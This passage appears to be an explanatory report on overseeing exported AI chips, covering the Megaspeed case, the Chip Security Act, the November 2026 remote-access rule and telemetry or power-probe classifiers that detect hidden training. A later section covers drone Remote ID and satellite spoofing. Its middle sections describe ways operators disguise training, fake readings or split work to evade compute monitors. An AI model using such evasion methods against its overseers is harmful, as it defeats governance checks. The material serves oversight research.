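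In early December 2026, NVIDIA made running Fleet Intelligence a condition of doing business with it, but this was not a legal requirement. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security had issued rules on remote access that, according to Martin, also require exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

### Megaspeed and the unopened boxes

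Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is the best-known test of whether NVIDIA can keep track of what a customer does with its chips. C4ADS linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to the company, but this does not show that any of the hardware was smuggled. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that the United States and Singapore had been investigating Megaspeed for more than a year over suspected diversion. Megaspeed denied any wrongdoing.

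According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the case drew far more attention after 29 October, when The New York Times reported on Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. The roundup says the newspaper reported that US intelligence officials had concluded she was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang. It says he acknowledged an affair with her and resigned on 12 November, and that NVIDIA reinstated him 11 days later. It also says he told the Senate committee that he had never given her sensitive information about NVIDIA and did not believe she was a spy. The reported relationship matters for oversight because NVIDIA was both selling to Megaspeed and checking what happened to the chips.

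Around the start of November, Huang defended NVIDIA's dealings with Megaspeed. Tom's Hardware quoted him as saying, "We've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one." But on 3 December he told senators that data centres often kept computers in their boxes for weeks or months before setting them up, and that NVIDIA had tried to inspect what Megaspeed received. According to The Korea Times, he said NVIDIA came to suspect that Megaspeed did not want every box inspected. NVIDIA's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a list of companies NVIDIA would not sell to.

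Both statements could be true, since a chip in a box has not been deployed. NVIDIA could have counted every working GPU and still not known what was in the boxes. Fleet Intelligence would not have shown what was in them either, because its agent needs a running server. The refusal was still a useful warning, and NVIDIA stopped sales in response, but this did not recover the chips Megaspeed already had.

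According to The Korea Times, Huang testified that NVIDIA had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, but was still investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had done so. The US Justice Department was also investigating. Blocking an inspection is a reason for suspicion, but it does not establish what was in the boxes or where they went.

A separate discovery in Shanghai is stronger evidence that chips are being diverted. Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* relays a Bloomberg report of NVIDIA Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre reportedly linked to Alice Huang. The server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it originally shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia, which it did not name. Gigabyte's records could show where the servers first went, but not who moved them to China. Malaysia's trade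 minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged NVIDIA to disclose which companies buy its GPUs, to help prevent unauthorised re-exports.

It is also unclear who was responsible for these checks inside NVIDIA. Lawmakers who interviewed both men said Huang described Teter as responsible for export compliance, but Teter told them he was not in charge of it. On 30 November, shortly before those interviews, NVIDIA had announced a new post of chief compliance officer, who will report to Huang and the board. At the hearing, Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, doubted whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

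### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make tracking a legal requirement. Representative Bill Huizenga, the bill's House sponsor, offered the most detailed public version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an addition to the annual defence bill in June 2026.

The amendment covers chips and computers in the US export categories 3A090, 4A090 and 5A002.z, along with close equivalents, if their makers design or market them for data centres. It leaves out ordinary processors (CPUs), network switches and gaming cards. Some of the smuggled GPUs that C4ADS traced belong to a series that NVIDIA uses in both gaming and data-centre products, so the amendment could miss some smuggled GPUs.

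The bill does not apply to chips inside the United States. Its main requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so it seems not to cover a chip that had already left the United States and has stayed with the same owner. The Commerce Department, which includes the Bureau of Industry and Security, could still use a separate power in the amendment to check where that chip is.

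Each covered chip would need a "chip security mechanism" that makes it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted it. The amendment allows four kinds:

- regular audits or inventories at the site where the chip is supposed to be;
- regular statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable;
- delay-based checks with a trusted landmark server;
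- any other method that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that the chip has not gone to a prohibited destination.

Under the second option, a US company could vouch for its chips only if it kept continuous control of them, including their operation, repair and disposal. This would suit a large American cloud company with its own data centres abroad, but not a company that sells servers and then loses track of them.

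Commerce could require different methods from different companies and regions. For example, it might accept a signed statement from an American company in Ireland but require delay-based checks from a new company in Malaysia. Senator Elizabeth Warren has described the goal as tagging every chip that leaves the United States. The June text would not guarantee that, since Commerce could accept audits instead.

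Fleet Intelligence would not automatically satisfy the law. A location the customer types in is not a delay-based check, and Commerce would have to decide whether the service as a whole gives enough confidence to qualify under the fourth option. NVIDIA would have a stronger case if it published a timing method that customers could not alter and extended attestation to Hopper chips.

### Reporting, records and remote shut-off

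The amendment would let Commerce require a report whenever a mechanism "fail[s] to confirm" that a chip has not been diverted, a much lower threshold than evidence of smuggling. A chip that stopped responding because of a broken network connection could trigger a report, although the rule would have to allow reasonable time for repairs. Evidence of tampering, such as an attempt to disable the check or fake its result, would also count.

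It is not yet settled who would have to report. The amendment tells Commerce to ask for public comment on guidance about whom the requirement should cover and how they should share information securely. The obligation could fall on the chip maker, the exporter, the owner or several of them.

The amendment also allows Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and to require companies along the supply chain to supply this information. The record would help with the problem Huang described, in which the chip maker loses track of chips after several sales. Keeping it is optional, but Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that it should be mandatory, partly because the record could later help governments verify an international treaty on AI.

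Breaking the rules would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US law on such exports. Commerce could waive the requirements if it found that they put too much burden on American companies' competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips not covered by the rules. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice with a quantitative justification.

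Critics have worried that tracking would lead to a remote shut-off function, often called a kill switch. Under the amendment, the law should not be read as directing Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing, which makes a chip change its behaviour or stop working depending on its location. The amendment does not forbid chip makers from building a kill switch, and it leaves open whether Commerce could require one under its other powers.

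A similar clause covers location checks that need physical changes to hardware. It largely resolves the complaint that redesigning a chip takes two to three years, because a company could comply through software, firmware or inspections instead. But it also means the law would not push companies towards stronger physical protection for the chip's key.

### How the bill changed

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). By then its deadlines were longer than in the May 2025 version. Rehman, who compared the two versions but has no legal training, suspects industry pressure was the reason. The June amendment loosened the reporting requirement further.

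| Requirement | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security mechanisms on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
| Reports of possible diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Final rule within one year must require them | Final rule within one year may require them |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
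| Making stronger mechanisms compulsory | Commerce must act | Commerce may act, within two years of the study | Commerce may act, within two years of the study |

These periods run from the day the bill becomes law, except where the table refers to the study. In the slowest case, stronger mechanisms would arrive about four years after enactment.

The March text required the first mechanisms to verify diversion "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires them only as far as they are consistent with Commerce's own recommendations, which are due 210 days after enactment. This would give Commerce more freedom to choose a weak standard, or to fit the standard to what its study finds feasible.

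Rehman also objects that the audits are only "periodic", so an owner could prepare for them. The alleged use of dummy servers in the Super Micro case makes this a serious concern. Commerce could require random visits in its final rule, since the wording does not prevent them.

### Where the bill stood in early December 2026

The bill had not become law by 4 December 2026. That day, the journalist Maggie Eastland reported that Scott had agreed the day before to include it in the final defence bill, along with two other measures on chips and chip-making equipment. His was the last approval needed, after those of House and Senate leaders. The combined text was still unpublished, and Congress had yet to pass it.

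The Chip Security Act had a good chance of becoming law as part of the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for the last half century. Late changes are possible, as in 2025, when a lobbying campaign led by NVIDIA and supported by the White House got a different chip measure removed from that year's bill. But according to Eastland, the Act had already survived the stage at which administrations usually press for final changes.

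Eastland's anonymous sources said the three measures had changed only minimally. Even a small change could matter, since replacing "may" with "must" would require Commerce to use a reporting power it could otherwise leave unused. If the president signs the bill in December 2026 with the June deadlines intact, Commerce will have to publish its proposed rules by about September 2027 and its final rule by December 2027.

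## What does a chip's location say about how it is used?

The Chip Security Act would help overseers find chips that have moved to a prohibited country, but a company can also use chips in another country over the internet. A developer in Shenzhen can rent a server in Malaysia, train a model on it and download the finished model. The server would pass every location check because it never left its approved building.

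### Location, user and use

Avellar and IAPS's Erich Grunewald divide the checks on exported chips into three kinds. End-location verification checks whether the chips are still where their export terms allow them to be. End-user verification checks whether the companies that buy the chips, or rent time on them, are legitimate. End-use verification checks whether anyone is using the computing power for a prohibited purpose.

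The study covers ten methods that the US government could introduce within about a year.

| Method | Rated effectiveness | Main cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **End location** | | | |
| Tracing export documents | Low | Reviewers' time | Forged papers and indirect sales |
| Site inspection | High | Trained staff and travel | Replica servers with false labels |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Secure cameras at each site | AI-generated video |
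| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Staff time on both sides | Staged or AI-generated video |
| Random return of chips | High | Storage and trained staff at embassies | Swapped serial numbers |
| Delay-based check | High | Landmark servers | Chips in transit or storage |
| **End user** | | | |
| Enhanced customer checks | Medium | Document collection and screening services | Hidden owners, and changes after the sale |
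| Audits of customer checks | Medium | Accredited auditors | Customers the exporter fails to report |
| **End use** | | | |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Low | Auditors with local knowledge | Front companies |
| Audits of computing supplied | Medium | Access to cloud companies' logs and bills | Work split between providers |

The ratings are the two researchers' judgement rather than test results. All three "high" ratings are for end-location methods, so the researchers are most confident in the checks that reveal least about what a chip is doing. Their rating for delay-based checks seems too high, since nobody has yet published a trial against an operator trying to hide that a chip had moved.

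In a random return request, an official picks a serial number, and the chip's owner has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office. An owner who had secretly sent the chip to China would struggle to get it back in time. Data centres already replace chips that fail (about 0.45% a year in one group of 1,056 GPUs that the study cites), so a few extra removals should not disrupt them much. But officials would first need a register of who owns each chip.

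### The November 2026 rule on remote use

US export rules already restricted the sale of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, but the rules on renting chips were less clear. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that its rules did not cover supplying computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to the law firm WilmerHale's guide *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

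The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips to a data centre that they know will provide a "significant volume of computing power" to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. It applies wherever the data centre is, and to access through an intermediary as well as direct rental. The Bureau decides on applications case by case.

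The threshold for a significant volume is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the threshold equals about 760 H100s. TechCrunch's estimate is 750, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The eight chips in Dublin come to about 1% of the threshold.

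A chip can come under the rule long after its export. If a data centre in Malaysia starts supplying a Chinese company with more than the threshold, the centre's owner or operator needs a licence, even though no chip has moved. Data centres that were already doing this when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or face future export restrictions.

The rule also covers customers that train or provide models for restricted companies (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). A firm in Singapore with no Chinese owners could therefore bring its data centre under the rule by training a model for a Chinese client.

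The Bureau exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products on a shopping site. To use this exemption, a data centre would need some evidence of what its customer's chips are doing. Showing that the customer is a retailer would not be enough, because a retailer could also train a language model.

WilmerHale questions whether the Bureau has the power to regulate a service that foreign companies provide. The Bureau had supported a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress. A company challenging the rule in court could cite that support.

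### What customer-identity checks add

Suppose the Toronto laboratory rents 1,000 H100s in Dublin, and its share register lists a holding company in Singapore that belongs to a parent company in Shanghai. This ownership would not change the chips' location or power readings, but the data centre would need a licence to supply the laboratory. The overseer could discover the need for a licence only by looking into who owns the laboratory.

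In the enhanced checks that Avellar describes, the exporter first collects documents showing the customer's registration number, owners, executives, data-centre addresses and intended use. It then compares the names with US government lists of restricted organisations, often through a commercial service that searches for links between companies. The comparison can fail if the service's data is out of date or misses an owner hiding behind several shell companies.

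Suppliers cannot avoid the November rule by not asking questions. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that knowledge under the rule includes being aware that something is highly probable. The Bureau expects exporters to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a data centre will not provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before going ahead.

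A data centre's operator may not know how its chips are used, because its direct customer may be a reseller. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and operators may need to learn about their customers' customers and how they use the capacity, but that existing contracts may not give them the right to ask.

Identity checks also go out of date. An exporter might approve a company in March that gives its login to a restricted firm in June. Avellar considers the checks useful for screening buyers before export but not for monitoring them afterwards.

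Even an auditor who knows a customer's true identity learns little from it about how the customer uses its chips. The auditor could compare the customer's declared use with its line of business, and might ask why a small biology laboratory needs thousands of chips. But a front company could avoid the question by registering as an AI developer, since almost any amount of computing would then look normal.

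### Estimating how much computing took place

A cloud company's logs and bills can show how much computing each customer could have done. For the audits in its table, Avellar's study gives a formula:

total operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation here is the share of the chips' peak speed that the customer actually achieves. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 chips for 30 days. Each has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly that of an H100, and the customer achieves 40% of it:

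1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 10²⁴ operations

A training run of 10²⁵ operations would take 10,000 chips about a month, or 1,000 chips nearly ten months. A US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, as Rahman and Tajdari note in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). At the same rate, 1,000 chips would take about eight years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

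The 40% utilisation figure is the least reliable number in this calculation. NVIDIA's standard utilisation counter measures how much of the time a chip was running any program, so it can show 100% while the chip does arithmetic at less than half its peak speed. Avellar suggests assuming a default value or inferring utilisation from power use, but power readings also have errors. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's documentation states an accuracy of ±5% for power readings on two old chip generations, but gives none for the energy counter on the chip used in the A100.

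An overseer can avoid the problem by calculating the maximum number of operations the chips could have performed. At 100% utilisation, the 1,000 chips could perform 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in the month with 16-bit numbers, or about 5.2 × 10²⁴ with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast. Either way, the customer could not have completed a run of 10²⁵ operations on those chips in that time.

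The ceiling limits the size of a training run but doesn't show what the customer trained, or whether it trained anything. The same 10²⁴ operations could be one large training run, ten smaller ones or a month of answering users' questions. The total is also a poor guide to danger. Avellar notes that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of computing.

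The November rule limits how much capacity a restricted company can use at one time, rather than its total use over a year. A company with 750 H100s would be just under the threshold, but at 40% utilisation it could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, nearly enough for the 10²⁵ run. Checking the company's annual total would reveal this, even though its capacity never crosses the threshold.

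### Telling training from other work

Researchers look for patterns in chips' activity to find out whether the chips are training a model. In each step of training, the chip runs the model on some data (the forward pass), works out how to change the model's parameters (the backward pass) and then changes them (the optimiser update). Running a finished model (inference) needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, and the optimiser update often causes a short dip in power use because the chip spends most of the update moving data to and from memory.

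Rahman and Tajdari tested whether ordinary telemetry is enough to detect these patterns. They recorded nine readings once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and the traffic between the chip and the rest of the server. Their data came from 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, about 117 GPU-hours in total. The runs covered training, inference and other work, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining.

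One classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It missed about 1% of training runs and wrongly flagged about 3% of other runs. Even a 3% false alarm rate can create a lot of work. If 100 chips out of 10,000 were secretly training a model, the classifier would flag about 99 of them, but also about 300 chips that were not, so three out of four alarms would be false. A regulator could raise the threshold for an alarm, but would then miss more training.

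They then tried to fool the classifier with 20 families of disguise, such as mixing training with inference, slowing the chip down or imitating cryptocurrency mining. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they trained the classifier on all but one family and tested it on the one left out. Average accuracy was 92.2%, but five of the 20 families had detection rates below 90%, and accuracy on the hardest ones ranged from 43% to 87%.

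These tests assumed that the operator could change the work but not the readings. That is reasonable when a cloud company is watching a tenant, because the company controls the server's underlying software. But a regulator watching the cloud company cannot safely assume this, because the company could send readings from an innocent job while running a forbidden one. Rahman and Tajdari say that chips would need extra hardware protection to prevent this. So their method is closer to being useful to cloud companies than to regulators.

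A sensor owned by the overseer would avoid the problem of false readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and measured the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even on models left out of its training data.

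Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings in which they disguised training as inference in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three, and it detected at least 99% of training under three of the four. The hardest disguise to detect used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small number of added parameters, and hid the short updates among long stretches of inference. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate on this disguise was 48% to 88%. Adding a rule based on the power dip raised the interval to between 98% and 100%, but they designed the rule with this disguise in mind. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69% compared with training the whole model openly.

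The experiment was easier than a real inspection would be. It used a single chip and models of up to 21 billion parameters, and every training recording contained at least one complete update. Some training runs go much longer than five seconds between updates, so a short recording could contain no updates at all. An overseer would also need access to the building to install probes and make sure nobody tampered with them.

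A classifier trained on examples of cheating may miss new kinds of cheating. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained a model only on permitted work and had it flag anything different. In 23.4 hours of recordings, it flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. When the operator alternated between training and permitted inference, it detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

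The method also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate, monitoring 1,000 GPUs separately would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day. The method also depends on the recordings of permitted work being complete and honest. An operator who secretly included forbidden training in them might teach the system to accept it.

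Measuring the power use of a whole data centre would be simpler than putting a sensor on every chip, which would be expensive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for the regular rhythm of training steps in total power use, and considers the case of an operator who tries to hide it. But it uses simulated data, because its author had no real measurements. Results from an actual data centre, with thousands of chips doing different jobs, would be much stronger evidence.

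*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) considers an overseer who trusts neither the server nor the chip. It measures how long certain computing tasks and memory operations take, which other work on the chip can slow down. These delays give some evidence of how busy the chip is, but the other experiments tried to establish more than that.

None of these methods identifies the model or its purpose. A classifier might correctly detect that a chip is training a model, but the overseer would still have to ask the customer whether it was a medical model or a weapons model. The classifier's result also wouldn't show whether the recommender exemption applies, since companies train recommender systems too.

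### What chip tracking cannot follow

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with access can copy it without moving a chip. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Someone could train such a model on 10,000 tracked chips and then run a copy on a single untracked server. The November rule also removed an earlier US export control on some model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), although the government had never enforced the wider set of rules it belonged to.

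Tracking also misses chips that were never in the system, such as smuggled chips, chips from makers outside the system and most gaming cards. Adding up the computing power of tracked chips therefore gives an upper limit for those chips only. If a developer has 1,000 tracked chips and another 1,000 equally powerful chips that the overseer does not know about, it can do up to twice as much computing as the overseer calculates.

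A customer can also split its work between providers. If it rents 250 chips from each of four cloud companies for a month, each company sees about 2.6 × 10²³ operations, and only someone with all four records can see the total of about 10²⁴. The customer might lose some speed if the chips had to exchange data over long distances, but not if it ran separate jobs at each site.

The November rule partly deals with this by adding up the capacity of linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected providers and stay below the threshold at each. If it used all the chips together for one training run, its lawyers and the Bureau might disagree about whether it had linked the data centres.

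Avellar proposes that cloud companies share information about large customers, as banks do to detect fraud. To add up a customer's computing use across companies, they would have to recognise the same customer under different names, which would depend on how well each company had checked who owned the account.

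## How are drones, robots and driverless vehicles tracked?

A drone's location reveals more about its use than an AI chip's does, because a chip can do forbidden work without leaving an approved building. If a drone flies over a prison yard at night, a record of its position shows what it did. The same is true of a car that leaves the road or a robot that enters an area reserved for people.

A position record doesn't show whether a person or software was steering, since a drone can follow the same path either way. US drone rules require a lot of data about where a drone is, but none about whether a pilot or software was flying it. International rules for automated cars do require a record of when the software was driving.

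### What a drone broadcasts

The United States requires most drones to identify themselves by radio during flight, under a system called Remote ID. The rules are in Part 89 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces them. They cover drones that owners have to register, so they exclude recreational drones weighing 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less. A drone can have Remote ID built in, or its owner can attach a broadcast module.

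| Information | Built-in Remote ID | Add-on module |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Drone's serial number or a session identifier | Module's serial number |
| Drone's latitude, longitude and altitude | Yes | Yes |
| Drone's velocity | Yes | Yes |
| Time of the position reading | Yes | Yes |
| Operator's position | Control station's latitude, longitude and altitude | Take-off point only |
| Emergency status, such as a low battery | Yes | No |

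According to the regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a drone with built-in Remote ID must send this information at least once a second, and each position must be no more than one second old when sent. The reported position must be within 100 feet (30 metres) of the true one, and the reported altitude within 150 feet (46 metres), 95% of the time.

The signal uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so anyone nearby can read it with a phone app. *Tyler Brennan and RaceDayQuads LLC v. Stephen Dickson* (Pillard, 2022), a court ruling on the system, cites an estimate that the signal reaches about a mile. The app shows the position of the control station, which is usually in the pilot's hands, but not the owner's name, which the FAA keeps in a registration database. A police officer or an angry neighbour can therefore find the pilot without knowing who they are.

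Someone who sees the same serial number on Monday and Friday knows that the same drone made both flights. A session identifier would hide the serial number from the public and change with each flight, so people could not link the flights from the identifier alone. It would not hide the control station. The regulations list session identifiers as an option, but in 2024 federal auditors still described them as something operators might be able to use in the future.

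Operators must not disable Remote ID equipment. eCFR's *Subpart B—Operating Requirement* requires them to land as soon as practicable if the broadcast stops in flight. A drone without Remote ID can fly only in areas the FAA has recognised for this purpose, and the pilot must be in the area and able to see it. Indoor flights are exempt.

The required fields do not include a digital signature, so a receiver cannot check who sent a message the way it could with a chip's attestation report. Someone with a suitable radio could broadcast the serial number of another person's drone, or report a drone that does not exist. An investigator would therefore want a sighting, a radar track or a measurement of the signal's direction to support the self-reported data.

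### How police use the signals

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Drones* (2024) that local police were barely using Remote ID. The tribal, state and local agencies it contacted knew little about the system and had received no guidance from the FAA on using it. One large police department had expected direct access to owners' details but found it had none.

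To find out who owned a drone, an officer had to send its serial number to one of 25 FAA liaison agents, who also worked on other problems such as drug smuggling by air and typically replied within 48 hours. Figures from a survey that Pillard cites imply that recreational flights average about 13 minutes, so the reply would usually arrive long after the drone had landed. All seven police agencies that GAO asked about this said that relying on the agents would significantly delay their response.

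The FAA has since improved access. In January 2026, it gave GAO documentation of an interface called DiSCVR, through which authorised users can look up a drone's registration and flight authorisation. The FAA also demonstrated an app to police at a conference in March. But GAO still lists the Department of Homeland Security's own app as unfinished, although the department expected to complete it by August 2025. The Justice Department chose not to take part in the interface and has no direct access to the FAA's drone information. GAO does not say how many cases Remote ID has helped to solve.

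### What the signals show about compliance

Researchers have used Remote ID to check whether drone operators follow the rules. *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (Wallace, Rice and colleagues, 2025), an FAA-funded study led by Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, looked at how high drones fly. The study used signals from sensors around 43 airports, heliports and similar sites, according to AIAA's *FAA Study Led by Embry-Riddle Warns of Drone Flights above 400 Feet* (2025).

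Drones generally have to stay within 400 feet of the ground. DroneXL (2025) reports that sensors recorded at least 573 flights that reached between 400 and 500 feet, and 781 that reached 500 feet or higher. Drones spent about 10% of their observed flying time at heights normally used by crewed aircraft.

Some of these flights may have been legal. The FAA may have approved them, and the study did not identify which ones had approval. Altitude errors could also make a legal flight look illegal, since the regulations allow an error of 100 feet and a drone at 350 feet could therefore report 450. Flights reported at 500 feet or higher are stronger evidence of violations, because most of them would have been over the limit even with an error that large. The study may also have missed some violations, because its sensors could not count drones that were not broadcasting, and pilots who ignore the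 altitude limit may also ignore the broadcast requirement.

A follow-up project by ASSURE, a university research alliance that works with the FAA, has more reassuring preliminary results. *Analyze Drone Traffic* finds that most flights in several urban areas are low, slow, short and close to the operator. It also finds that a significant share of flights exceed the height limits on the FAA's maps of controlled airspace near airports, and it reports problems with data quality.

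There is less evidence on how many drones broadcast at all. Rupprecht Law counted 4,612 registered aircraft from four makers that appeared not to comply with Remote ID, or 61.83% of the group, which implies a group of about 7,500. Owners had registered 865,505 drones in the United States by mid-2022, so the percentage should not be applied to drones in general. The count also comes from an opponent of the rule, since the firm is the practice of the lawyer who argued the case against it. Spotting drones by radar or camera and checking how many were sending a signal would give a better estimate.

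### The privacy challenge in *Brennan v. Dickson*

Tyler Brennan, a drone user who owns the retailer RaceDayQuads, asked a federal appeals court in Washington to strike down the Remote ID rule. He argued that the rule amounted to constant government tracking without a warrant and so violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. He accepted that Remote ID was appropriate when tied to real safety and security concerns.

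The court ruled against Brennan in July 2022. Because he wanted the whole rule removed, he had to show that it would be unlawful in every situation. The court thought that drone pilots generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the position of their drones in open air. Pillard gave three reasons why the rule did not authorise the kind of surveillance that can violate the Fourth Amendment even in public places.

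The rule requires owners to install equipment but does not direct police to monitor it. The broadcasts are also short, local and occasional. Pillard contrasted them with the tracking in two earlier cases, one in which the government obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone locations and another in which police followed a car by GPS for 28 days. The public signal does not name the owner, and the rule let only the FAA match a serial number to a name, for airspace safety and security.

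Brennan also warned that the government could follow pilots continuously or locate them at home. The court did not decide whether that would be lawful, because he had not shown that it had happened to him or was about to. A pilot with evidence of such tracking could still bring a case.

Two later developments make that question more practical. The court's third reason relied on limits on who could see the registration data, and Pillard noted that the FAA would have to amend its public notice about those records before sharing them more widely. The FAA amended the notice in September 2023 and can now share registration details with agencies investigating violations of any law they enforce. DiSCVR also makes the lookup faster.

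The Embry-Riddle study also shows that someone with enough sensors can collect these local signals across many sites and keep them. The court saw no reason to think that government agencies would spend the time and resources on extended surveillance, and the FAA had said it had no plans to store the broadcasts. The study was for air traffic research, not police surveillance, but if a city installed a network of receivers and kept records of every flight for years, those records would be much more like the phone data in the earlier case.

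### Flights beyond visual range

The FAA has proposed rules for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, but they were not in force in early December 2026. Until they take effect, a small drone's pilot has to keep it in view, or use an observer who can, unless the FAA grants an exemption. Remote ID rules apply with or without that exemption.

The FAA published its Part 108 proposal in August 2025. The White House office that reviews regulations had been examining the final version since 10 July 2026, and the legal deadline for issuing it was 7 December, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The final rule could differ from the proposal.

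The proposal would require drones flying beyond visual range to carry lights and broadcast Remote ID, according to an FAA fact sheet. Some could weigh up to 1,320 pounds (600 kg) with cargo. Operators of smaller, lower-risk drones would need a permit, and those with larger aircraft or more complex flights would need a certificate. Operators could buy automated traffic data from an approved service or get approval to supply their own, according to NBAA (2025), a business aviation association.

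Drones would also normally have the right of way over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their location, according to *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (Ray, 2026). The exceptions include aircraft taking off or landing and flights over the most densely populated areas. Many commenters objected that this would be confusing.

On long flights, Remote ID's main weakness for an overseer is its limited range. A receiver near a delivery drone could read the control station's coordinates, but the station might be in another city, where a receiver would be too far away to pick up the drone's signal. Sending the same data over the internet would solve this. The FAA dropped an internet requirement from the original Remote ID rule, partly because of technical difficulties, and told GAO in May 2026 that the Part 108 rule would provide a way forward. Internet reporting would also make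 the data easier to collect centrally, and the court had counted the lack of central collection in the original rule's favour.

### When the satellite signal is wrong

Even an honest operator's drone can broadcast a false position if its satellite receiver is wrong. Satellite signals are weak, so a nearby transmitter can easily drown them out with noise on the same frequency, which is called jamming. A jammed receiver may lose some of the satellites and give a less accurate position, or it may give no position at all.

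Spoofing, the sending of false signals, is harder to notice. The receiver picks up imitation satellite signals and calculates a plausible but wrong position. A drone that navigates by satellite may then fly off course while reporting that it is on course. An investigator who later read the Remote ID record would see a normal-looking flight path that the drone did not fly.

Europe's Galileo system has a free service, Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), that helps receivers reject forged data. The European Union declared it operational in July 2025. Each satellite sends its navigation data, which include its orbit and clock corrections, followed by a short code computed with a secret key. The satellite typically reveals the key about 30 seconds later, when it is too late for a forger to use it. The receiver then uses the key to check the code, and checks that the key belongs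 to a chain that Galileo has signed.

The service does not protect the signal's arrival time, which the receiver also needs. An attacker can record authentic signals at one place and replay them at another with the codes intact. Suppose the replay delays every signal by the same time, D. In the positioning equation from earlier, both sides grow by the same amount:

c × (arrival time + D − sending time) = distance to the satellite + c × (b + D)

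The receiver calculates a clock error of b + D instead of b, and it calculates its position as that of the antenna that made the recording. The codes would pass as long as D is short enough for the receiver to accept the messages as current.

OSNMA doesn't prevent jamming either, since a receiver cannot authenticate a signal it cannot pick up. It also covers only Galileo, so a receiver that also uses unauthenticated GPS signals could still calculate a false position. A good receiver checks for other signs of interference, such as a sudden jump in its clock or a position that conflicts with its motion sensors. An overseer can compare the drone's reported position with where ground receivers locate its radio signal.

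### What an automated car records

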